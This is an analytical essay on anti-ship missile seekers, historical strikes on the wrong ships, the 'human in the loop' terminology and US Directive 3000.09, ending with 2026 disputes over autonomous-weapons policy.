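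The idea has returned in the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which adds a "maritime seeker" to the current missile, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons. The Navy ran a quick assessment in the summer of 2025, but DOT&E found the data insufficient to judge whether the missile would be effective. Tomahawk has meanwhile gained a radio link. An earlier DOT&E description lists the ability to "be redirected to an alternate target during flight", so a person can now change the target after launch if the link works and there is fresh information to send.

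### Ships that missiles hit by mistake

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocets at a group of British ships. The pilots were looking for an aircraft carrier but had only a radar contact. By the usual account, the British warships launched chaff, and the missiles flew past it and hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that had no decoys. Twelve men died. Military.com's *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy Was Fired by an Iraqi Business Plane* lists the ship and the destroyer HMS Sheffield among the British losses to Exocets.

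Argentina's missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor instead of a carrier because the pilots had not identified what they were firing at and the Exocet seeker could not distinguish between a carrier and a large merchant ship. Atlantic Conveyor was still a lawful target, because Britain was using it to carry military helicopters and stores to the war, but that was luck. The seeker would have attacked a hospital ship in the same position just as readily.

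In December 1988, during an exercise about 80 miles northwest of Kauai, Hawaii, an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Constellation fired a practice Harpoon missile without a warhead at a target ship. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek, which was not part of the exercise. It struck the superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman. The Los Angeles Times article *Missile Kills Merchant Ship’s Crewman* relays the Navy's account that the guidance system had locked on to the wrong ship. The aircraft was beyond visual range of both ships when it fired.

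The Navy and the ship's captain disagreed about who was at fault. The Los Angeles Times article *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports the Navy's position that Jagvivek had entered a closed area, about which the Navy had issued a notice four days earlier. The captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said he had followed a course given by the missile range, whose staff told him 40 minutes before the missile struck that he was clear of the area.

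The Navy gave the missile's nominal range as 65 miles and its speed as 684 miles an hour, so its flight would have taken less than six minutes. If the captain was right about the 40 minutes, the Navy had more than half an hour between clearing him and firing. In that time his ship could have sailed several miles, and an aircraft could have checked its position. A Navy spokesman said that a thorough search of the area before firing was standard practice. If the Navy did search, it either missed a ship 550 feet long or fired anyway. Whether or not the captain had strayed, the seeker worked normally when it attacked a ship in its basket, which people had failed to keep clear.

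The attack off Lebanon in July 2006 shows a third way to hit the wrong ship. According to Israeli sources cited in Admiralty Trilogy's *Hanit Analysis*, fighters on the coast used positions from coastal radars to fire at least two C-802 missiles at the Israeli corvette Hanit. One hit the corvette and killed four of its crew. Another missed it, locked on to the small Cambodian-registered merchant ship Moonlight and sank it.

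Sources differ on nearly every detail. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) dates the attack to 21 July, which must be wrong, because the Israeli newspaper Globes (2006) published the inquiry's findings on 20 July. Admiralty Trilogy gives 14 July. The Naval Institute also suggests that the crew fired the first missile high to distract the corvette's defences, and that this missile hit the merchant ship. If so, the crew may have cared little where it came down, and the fault lies mostly with them. If Admiralty Trilogy is right, they aimed both missiles at a warship and one of them found the merchant ship by itself.

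The corvette Hanit was about 16 km from the coast and the freighter Moonlight between 35 and 70 km, so they were at least 19 km apart. After missing Hanit, a missile travelling at 250 metres per second would have flown for at least 76 seconds before hitting Moonlight. StrategyPage places both ships about 60 km out, which would make the miss much easier to understand but contradicts the Israeli inquiry. A missile that still has fuel after missing its target can keep searching, so a crew that considers only the area around the intended ship will overlook other ships farther along the line of flight.

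The attack on USS Stark in 1987 involved a different kind of error. If it was a mistake, as Iraq said, the pilot misidentified the ship and the Exocets hit the one he had fired at. A seeker that simply follows the operator's choice cannot correct such an error, but one that could recognise ships might have turned away from an American frigate if the pilot had set it to attack an Iranian tanker.

### What newer seekers recognise

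An older seeker uses radar echoes to detect a large object and its position. An infrared camera, which forms an image from heat, can also show the object's shape. A container ship has a long, flat row of boxes and a tall crew block, usually near the stern, while a destroyer has a gun and a different arrangement of mast and funnel. The missile's processor can compare these features with a stored description of the target and reject the container ship even if its radar echo is stronger than the destroyer's.

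The Naval Strike Missile works this way according to its Norwegian maker, Kongsberg, which advertises an infrared seeker that recognises ships by itself. DOT&E's *Over-The-Horizon Weapon System (OTH-WS)*, on the US Navy's version of the system, states that it takes targeting data from other platforms or airborne sensors and "requires no firing unit support after launch", but does not describe image matching. After the 2024 flight tests, DOT&E judged that it had too little data to establish the weapon's effectiveness or lethality, although three live firings in 2021 had shown potential. The official record thus documents a fire-and-forget missile, but not how well it distinguishes one ship from another.

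Recognising a moving ship is harder than recognising a place. When the National Research Council reviewed the technology in 2005, cruise missiles already compared the ground below them with stored terrain and images. A hill looks much the same on every pass, but a missile may see a ship from the side, bow or stern, and a second ship may hide part of it. The council found that poor light, weather, viewing angle and obstructions limited most methods of automatic target recognition. Sensors and processors have improved a great deal since then, but missiles still encounter rain and awkward angles, so results from clear weather are a poor guide to how they will perform in a winter battle.

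The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* (2024) describes how Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) finds and attacks a ship. The missile flies towards the target area by satellite and inertial navigation. On the way, it can detect enemy radars and change its route to avoid them, and it can receive new information about threats over a data link. In the target area, its infrared seeker searches for ships, classifies them by comparing them with parameters in a stored "threat target library", and aims at a vulnerable point on the one it attacks.

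Much of this matches official sources. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, which covers the 2024 fiscal year, states that LRASM flies to an initial point and then uses its own sensors to "locate, identify, and provide terminal guidance to the target". The 2019 edition lists a radio-frequency sensor and an infrared one. The radio-frequency sensor can pick up signals from a warship's air-defence radar, which a merchant ship does not give off, and the infrared sensor can then check the shape of whatever is in that direction. If the warship has switched its radar off, the missile has to rely more on the infrared image.

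In an early test, which Lockheed Martin announced and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, a B-1B bomber sent the missile updates on the position of its target, a mobile ship, during the flight. The missile then switched to autonomous guidance, found and verified the target, and hit it at the planned point. In the published account, nobody on the bomber confirmed the match, so "verified" here means that the missile matched its sensor data with the target information it had been given. Hitting one test ship does not show that the missile would find the right ship among five.

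Later tests leave the same gap. In March 2024, the Navy fired four LRASMs together at one moving target, and DOT&E concluded the missile can hit a ship "under the benign conditions used during the integrated flight test". DOT&E asked for more realistic threats in future trials and said it could not yet assess how effective the missile would be in operations. Its published account mentions no test with merchant ships in the search area. The Navy may have simulated such cases or described them in classified reports, but outsiders cannot check how reliably the missile would avoid hitting a neutral ship.

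The Navy fielded the current version, LRASM 1.1, in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. That testing was still under way in June 2026, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026). It may also become harder for the public to check test results. The Project On Government Oversight found that the Pentagon had removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, although the files were still there. The Pentagon cited operational security.

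### Stored signatures and learned recognition

A threat library seems to work like a conventional computer program. Somebody measures or models a class of warship, stores its features, and sets how closely an object must match them. If the missile mistakes a ferry for a warship, an engineer can look up the entry that matched it, just as they can look up the speed limits in Phalanx. Chakour (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*, a report sponsored by the Pentagon, writes that conventional weapons rely mostly on "a preprogrammed set of rules". In learned recognition, by contrast, engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled images, and it adjusts millions of internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly. The network can handle angles and lighting that nobody described in advance, but no single entry explains why it mistook a ferry for a frigate.

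Official descriptions place LRASM closer to the first approach, since they repeatedly mention the library and do not mention learning. The next version, LRASM C-3, is to have an improved library, longer range and a link that works beyond the horizon. The Navy planned to have it ready for early use by September 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* adds that AI helps C-3 with "target discrimination" and identifying and tracking moving targets.

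The trade magazine may be right. "Artificial intelligence" can mean a trained network, but people also use it for route planning and ordinary pattern matching, and the magazine's list includes mission planning and coordinated attacks. The missile could also combine a trained network with a stored library. The network would extract features from the infrared image, and conventional software would compare them with the library's entries. People could inspect the library, but the missile would still make mistakes that nobody could trace to an entry in it. There is no public account of how the software works, so we can conclude that LRASM uses stored signatures, but not what role, if any, learned recognition plays.

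When a navy adds a new enemy frigate to a missile's target library, it can test whether the missile recognises the frigate and check that the old entries are unchanged. Retraining a neural network on images of the same frigate may also alter how the network classifies other ships, so the navy has to test those again.

### The operator's choice

Better recognition lets operators choose a more specific target than a Harpoon crew could, and the missile can follow that choice more faithfully. Suppose a crew wants to attack a particular destroyer sailing with two supply ships, while a ferry passes nearby. With an older radar seeker, the crew can only hope that the missile locks on to the destroyer. A seeker that recognises the destroyer ignores the other three ships, and if it finds no match it can, depending on its settings, fly on without attacking.

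The same seeker, with no change in hardware, can also be used when the crew has not chosen a particular ship. A commander who has only a report of destroyers in the area, and no position for any of them, could launch the missile with an instruction to attack any ship of that class. People would then have chosen the class and the area, while the missile would determine which ship, with several hundred people aboard, it attacks. Diplomats and lawyers dispute whether this amounts to selecting a target.

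*Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a description from NAVAIR, the US Navy command that buys the weapon, states that "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" will let the missile use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets". Pinpointing specific targets serves the operator's choice, but with less precise cueing the operator may know less about where the target is and what else is around it. The description also presents the missile's reduced dependence on surveillance aircraft and network links as an advantage, although these are how people could correct a choice during the flight.

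Firing from farther away can cancel the safety gained from a better seeker. Suppose there is one other vessel per 200 square km. At a range of 100 km, the area the target could have reached contains an average of 0.6 bystanders, and the older seeker might attack any of them. At 400 km, the area contains almost ten. A newer seeker that mistakes only one bystander in twenty for the target would still put an average of about 0.5 ships at risk, almost as many as the older seeker at 100 km.

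The effect grows with range. The War Zone puts LRASM's range at 200 to 300 miles (roughly 320 to 480 km) and cites budget documents that give C-3 the range of a related land-attack missile, which can reportedly fly up to 600 miles. At the speed assumed above, a target could move almost 60 km during such a flight, so the circle would cover about 11,000 square km and contain some 56 other vessels. To keep the expected number of wrongly accepted bystanders at 0.6, the seeker could accept only about one in ninety. These densities and error rates are invented, and a seeker that chooses the best match would do better than one that takes the first. But the example shows why C-3 needs its longer-range radio link as much as its improved library. A position update near the end of the flight excludes most bystanders from the search before the seeker has to evaluate any of them.

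A seeker that recognized a ship's class perfectly could still hit the wrong ship. In 1982 Britain and Argentina both had Type 42 destroyers, including Britain's HMS Sheffield, so an Argentine missile could not have used a stored outline of that class to distinguish British ships from Argentine ones. An outline also cannot show that a crew has surrendered or that a rescue ship is alongside taking off the wounded. The people who launch the missile may know these things when they fire, but the situation may have changed by the end of a 27-minute flight. They could redirect a Tomahawk in that time if its link was working and somebody was still watching the target.

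## In, on and out of the loop, and the American categories

A crew that fires at a ship 400 km away decides to fire almost half an hour before the missile hits anything. The crew is "in the loop" in one common sense, because the missile flies only if a person launches it, but not in another, because nobody approves the attack on the ship that the seeker selects. The phrase does not appear in the Pentagon's written policy, which classifies weapons by who selects the target, but American officials often use it when they describe that policy.

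### Where the loop comes from

Weapons experts took the term "in the loop" from control engineering, where a loop is a circuit of feedback. A driver keeping a car in its lane sees it drift, turns the wheel, sees the new position and corrects again. Engineers call this control with a man in the loop, because the information passes through a person every time round.

Gunnery was an early subject of such research. In 1942 a team at Tufts College in Massachusetts began studying the US Army's anti-aircraft artillery. Its work led to a simulator for tracking aircraft with a gun director, the device that works out where a gun should point. Later researchers classified tracking tasks by what the operator knows. In compensatory tracking, he sees only the error, the gap between where he is aiming and where he should be, and tries to close it. In pursuit tracking, he sees the target and his own aim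 separately, so he can anticipate the target's next move. In precognitive control, he has practised a regular movement often enough to make the right correction before any error appears.

An engineer would therefore say a person is in the loop only while that person learns the result of each action and can still change the next one. By this standard, a crew that has fired a Harpoon is not in the loop, because nothing it does after launch affects the missile. Phalanx has a feedback loop that corrects the aim during a burst, but it runs from the radar through the computer to the gun mount. In manual mode, the operator presses a button to start this loop but is not part of it.

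In the debate about weapons, being "in the loop" came to mean giving permission rather than making continuous corrections. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, spread the three terms that diplomats and journalists now use. Under its definitions, a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both "without any human input or interaction". The report did not claim to have invented this division, noting that robotic weapons "are often divided" in this way.

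Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop, a condition that many later users of the terms have dropped. An override switch is therefore not enough to exempt a weapon from the ban that the organisation wanted. Somebody has to establish whether the supervisor could use the switch in time, which depends on the people and circumstances as much as on the weapon.

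### Which loop, and at what moment

Phalanx can fit all three definitions. In manual mode it fires only when the operator presses the button, so he is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires by itself, but he can override it, so he is on the loop. But a missile flying at 900 metres per second crosses the stretch where the gun is most useful in 1.3 seconds, and few people could notice a mistake and stop the gun in that time. Under the condition in *Losing Humanity*, the attacker's speed then makes the same gun, with the same crew, count as fully autonomous.

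A fire-and-forget missile is harder to classify. It delivers force only after a human command, the launch, so it meets the definition of an in-the-loop weapon. But after launch it searches, picks an echo and attacks, and nobody can stop it, so it also sounds like an out-of-the-loop weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists fire-and-forget missiles among "human in the loop" weapons because people have identified the targets. This is fair when the missile hits the ship its crew intended, but in 1988 a practice Harpoon hit the freighter Jagvivek after a human had approved an attack on a different target.

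Saxton's question about which loop people mean has at least three possible answers. They may mean the mission (whether to use the weapon in this place at this time), the target (which object to attack) or the shot (when to fire and how to steer).

| Loop | Phalanx, automatic mode | Phalanx, manual mode | Fire-and-forget anti-ship missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Target | Gun | Gun proposes, operator accepts or refuses | Crew chooses a ship, seeker chooses among the echoes it finds |
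| Shot | Gun | Operator fires, gun corrects its aim | Crew launches, missile steers |

If the loop is the mission, a person is in it for every weapon in the table, and even for a naval mine, because somebody decides to lay it. A promise to keep humans in that loop would therefore not rule out any of these weapons. If the loop includes all the steering, people have been out of it since 1943, when German torpedoes began to home on propeller noise. Only the target loop separates the weapons people argue about from those hardly anyone objects to.

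The table also leaves out the time between the human decision and its effect. A crew may switch Phalanx to automatic in the morning and see it fire in the evening at a missile nobody knew about that morning. A captain who launches a Harpoon at a ship 100 km away decides less than ten minutes before impact and knows which ship he wants to hit. By the usual labels, the Phalanx crew is on the loop and can intervene, while the captain is either in the loop or out of it, depending on who is speaking. But the captain made the more specific decision, with more recent information.

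An official who promises a human in the loop should be able to say what the human decides and how long before the attack he decides it, because without both details the promise can apply to almost any weapon in service.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced a version from November 2012, which Human Rights Watch (2013) described as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of armed systems with autonomous functions, whether lethal or not. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire. The directive leaves out mines even though a contact mine attacks without anyone's approval and so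 raises the same questions.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to the target, provided that a person still decides which targets to attack.

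Writers often pair these categories with the loop terms, but the two sets of terms don't match well. The Congressional Research Service equates the directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones. Under the directive, supervised weapons are also autonomous, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted of the earlier version in a briefing paper. The difference matters when an official denies having autonomous weapons. If a navy's only such weapon is Phalanx, the denial could be true on the Congressional Research Service's reading but would be false under the directive's definition.

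The two main definitions also use different tests, capability for autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's intent for semi-autonomous ones. A missile meets both definitions if it can pick out a destroyer by itself but the Navy intends to fire it only at destroyers an officer has chosen. The approval rules resolve this overlap by exempting a weapon that the Pentagon intends to use only as a semi-autonomous system.

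These categories depend on the meaning of target selection, which the directive defines as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". This definition does not set a minimum amount of information the operator must have, or a limit on how long before the attack he may decide. The definition of a specific target group is stricter. The group must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a particular model of tank or aircraft. An officer who orders a missile to attack any destroyer of a certain class has therefore not selected a target under American policy, even if he has marked on the chart the area where the missile may search.

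### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The sentence in the directive that officials quote most often requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that no fixed level would suit every weapon and every kind of war, and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

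The phrase would mean little by itself, but it comes with more specific duties, and an engineer could test a weapon against several of them. A weapon has to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. Its displays must show clearly which actions the machine will perform and which the operator must perform. The operator also needs clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon has to test weapons against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures.

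The limit on time and area would have mattered off Lebanon in 2006, where by one account a missile missed an Israeli corvette, flew on and sank a merchant ship at least 19 km away. A missile without a radio link could not have received new instructions after the miss, so the American rule would have required it to end the attack unless its crew had intended it to search that far. How well the rule protects bystanders therefore depends on the commander's intentions. A commander who accepts a large search area can comply with the rule while using a missile that searches the whole area.

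The directive also calls on the services to minimise the chance and consequences of failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" rather than avoiding risk by never attacking. Failures include human error, jamming and decoys as well as faulty code. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already defined an unintended engagement as one that harmed people or objects the operators had not meant to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows.

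### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Two of them are the same at both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

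Most of the weapons described so far do not need this review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft, or bases with people in them, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower procedures. The supervised weapons may attack only equipment, and only in local defence. The remaining exemptions cover similar defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

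| Type of weapon and use | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Harpoon fired at one known destroyer | No |
| Operator-supervised, local defence | Weapon, while an operator can stop it | Phalanx against incoming missiles | No |
| Operator-supervised, other uses | Weapon, while an operator can stop it | Armed drone searching for vehicles under supervision | Yes |
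| Autonomous without supervision | Weapon | Missile sent to attack any destroyer of a class | Yes |

The exemption for local defence closely fits Phalanx. The gun protects a crewed ship, the crew can override it, and its main targets are uncrewed missiles. The exemption fits less well when the target is a small boat with people aboard. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "materiel" and does not itself explain how to treat a crewed target. Newer versions of the gun have an infrared camera that lets an operator choose the boat as a target, which avoids the problem as long as the crew uses it that way.

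An exempt weapon skips only the review by senior officials. It must still undergo testing and legal review and allow appropriate human judgment. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for a weapon that is not exempt, in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, American law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

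None of this requires a human in the loop. The phrase does not occur in the directive, which sets out how officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 introduction to autonomy with Scharre and later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that the revised directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He also called the revision "not a major policy change".

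People have long misread American policy as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch announced that the 2012 directive required, "for now", a human in the loop for decisions about lethal force. The Congressional Research Service has corrected news reports that American policy forbids lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security suggests that on a natural reading of the directive the American military does not currently authorise the deployment of any fully autonomous weapon for attack. That may be true, but the text does not establish it, because the directive provides a route to approval. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether any weapon has been approved this way.

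### One missile, two categories

Fire-and-forget missiles avoid the senior review through a clause that classes them as semi-autonomous if their users follow certain procedures. The procedures must "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its acquisition basket are ones an operator has selected. The clause does not require the seeker to recognise anything, so it relies on the crew's knowledge of what is on the sea ahead of the missile. That knowledge was the only protection available before designers could build a seeker able to distinguish a frigate from a ferry.

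The wording is looser than it first appears, because a probability can be maximised and still be low. In the earlier example of a ship 400 km away, with an average of one other vessel per 200 square km, a position update halfway through the flight raises the chance that the target is alone in the area it could have reached, but only to about 9 per cent. If no better procedure is available, the crew has arguably maximised the probability, even though the missile is still very likely to find a bystander within reach.

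The clause also covers only the moment when the seeker switches on. Afterward, the missile may miss its target and keep searching, or another ship may enter the area. The general limits on time and area apply to those cases, but the crew's procedures could satisfy the clause without addressing either case.

Two identical missiles can also fall into different categories. If a crew fires one at a destroyer that a helicopter is watching, the operator has selected an individual target, so the missile is semi-autonomous. If a crew fires the other at any destroyer of that class in a strait, the operator has selected only a class of target, so the missile is autonomous. Because nobody is supervising it, it needs approval from the senior officials.

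An inspector who took both missiles apart would find no difference between them. The directive deals with this by placing duties on users as well as designers. Officers in charge of American operations must not use a weapon outside the exemptions, or modify it to work outside them, without the required approval. The second crew's commander would therefore break the policy by ordering the launch without that approval. But the evidence of a breach would be in the orders and targeting data, which outsiders rarely see.

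The same thing happens with newer weapons. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets by themselves and work in groups. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack each target. On that account, a weapon that could be autonomous is being used as a semi-autonomous one. A foreign government watching the drones cannot verify this, and the user could change it with an order or a software setting.

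There is still a good reason to classify weapons by how they are used. If capability alone decided the category, the first missile would need the same high-level approval as the second, even though its crew had chosen the ship. Navies might then prefer simpler seekers, which are easier to classify but more likely to hit a civilian ship such as a ferry.

### The arguments of 2026

The meaning of these terms became part of a contract dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports the company's position that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should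 make the final decision to use force. Anthropic was already supplying AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

The two parts do not cover the same weapons. If "fully autonomous" means that nobody can intervene, the first part would allow a gun that fires by itself while a sailor can stop it, but the second would not, because no human makes the final decision. The directive does not define "fully autonomous", so it offers little help to a lawyer drafting such a clause. Anthropic's argument about reliability also differs from a moral objection to machines that kill, because it could cease to apply if the technology improved, while the demand for a human decision could remain regardless of any improvement.

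In April the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the text, a new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". In June, however, a Pentagon official answering questions about the document told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

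The doctrine and the official statement can be reconciled only if the statement is read narrowly. The doctrine describes a possible future, while the statement describes the present. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the results. Phalanx is harder to reconcile with the statement, because it has selected and struck targets by itself since 1980. The statement remains true if a gun that follows fixed rules is not an "AI technology", or if the only critical decision is to switch it on. Few members of the public who heard "always" would have understood the statement that way.

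On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum neither orders the Pentagon to remove human judgment from the policy nor requires a human in the loop. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches a weapon and can stop it would meet that definition more easily than one who must approve every attack.

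Other clauses require the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum names no company and does not explicitly mention usage limits, but the interpretation is plausible because a contractual ban on a use is a way to prevent it. If the firm is right, limits on autonomy will have to come from the government's own rules, and the wording of the directive will matter more.

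The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by 4 December, so the 2023 text is still the only one outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it, given how quietly the targeting doctrine changed. If it did, the law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of the change.

The Pentagon has meanwhile pressed ahead with the forces that would use such weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. She also lists deadlines for sending the president a nominee for commander,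 due by 7 January, and for talks with Congress about new powers, but she lists none for a revised directive.

Some evidence also suggests that the Pentagon struggles to apply its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The audit did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09, and some projects were at an early stage. But the directive requires monitoring arrangements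 to be in place before any autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, so the three uncertain answers would matter if they concerned such a weapon.

### Proposals to redraw the categories

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon focuses too narrowly on autonomy in individual weapons, such as drones. Command software can combine reports from many sensors, choose a target and assign it to the closest drone. The paper would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any agent, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one", that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

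The directive's current text already covers part of this case. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, and the directive defines an operator as a person. If software picks the target and a drone strikes it, no person has made the selection, so the drone is not semi-autonomous. The gap CSIS has in mind is more likely to arise when the Pentagon buys the software separately. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and a program that runs in a command post may not look like part of one until somebody connects it to a weapon.

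A wider definition could also cover too much. CSIS would apply the directive to any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that sorts satellite images or schedules fuel deliveries. Its formal definition is less likely to reach that far because it keeps the words "selecting and engaging". The Pentagon could get most of the benefit by stating that a weapon system includes any software that chooses its targets.

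Just Security takes the more conservative view that the categories are sound but need more precise definitions. In its main example, reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it 20 minutes later. By the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The formation was a specific target group when the commander approved the attack, but a tank driving at 30 km an hour could be 10 km away after 20 minutes, somewhere in an area of more than 300 square km. Tanks from other units may be there too, and a drone that recognises only the model of tank cannot tell which ones the commander chose.

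The directive explicitly rules out general classes and specific types of target, so Just Security is less convincing when it suggests that the directive only hints at excluding broad targets such as "any armored vehicle". But the directive has no rule for when a group stops being the one the operator selected. A revision could require the weapon to track the group continuously, or have the selection expire after a set time or once the targets have moved a set distance. Either rule would give the crew of an anti-ship missile a firmer limit than an instruction to maximise a probability.

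The best argument for keeping the categories is that they do not depend on the technology inside the weapon. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, a test that applies equally to a 1970s radar seeker and a neural network trained last year. Categories based on artificial intelligence would need revision whenever the technology changed, and would leave out older weapons that attack by themselves. Congress also relies on the present terms, since its annual report on approved weapons would be hard to compare from year to year if the Pentagon kept changing them.

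The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the September deadline, doubts that any definition will be enough and proposes hard-coding human control into the weapons. That would fix the main weakness of a policy based on intended use, because a commander could not turn a semi-autonomous missile into an autonomous one by giving it a vaguer order. The drawbacks would depend on what the code required. A missile that could not attack without a current target from its operator would be useless when the enemy jammed the link. A Phalanx that always required approval would lose its automatic mode, and its operator would have under four seconds from first tracking to approve fire against the fastest missiles.

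## What it means for a weapon to select a target

American policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, and the CCW's expert group arrived at much the same test. In September 2026, after three years of drafting, the group adopted a report whose paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In the CCW texts, "engage" covers only the attack itself once there is a target, not the whole sequence from detection to effect. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that no participant in the talks had proposed a rival meaning for the word. But a Harpoon fired at a known destroyer also carries out its attack alone, so the definition must rely on selection, rather than engagement, to separate autonomous weapons from ordinary guided ones.

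### An object, a group, a class or an area

Suppose twelve ships are in a strait: an enemy destroyer sailing with two frigates, another destroyer of the same class sailing alone, and eight merchant ships. A captain about to fire a missile could specify the destroyer in the formation, which leaves the missile nothing to select. He could specify the formation, which leaves three ships to select from, or the destroyer class, which leaves two. Or he could specify only an area and an hour, in which case the missile might select any of the twelve.

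Diplomats and the Pentagon both consider a missile's use more autonomous when a captain names a class of ship to attack than when he chooses a formation, even though naming the class leaves the missile fewer ships to choose from. The distinction depends on whether the captain knows which ships the missile might hit, not on how many there are. A captain who chooses a formation of three ships has those ships in mind, and somebody can check that they are enemy warships. A captain who names a class, such as destroyers, may know of only one such ship, or none, so the missile may sink a ship that nobody on his side knew was there.

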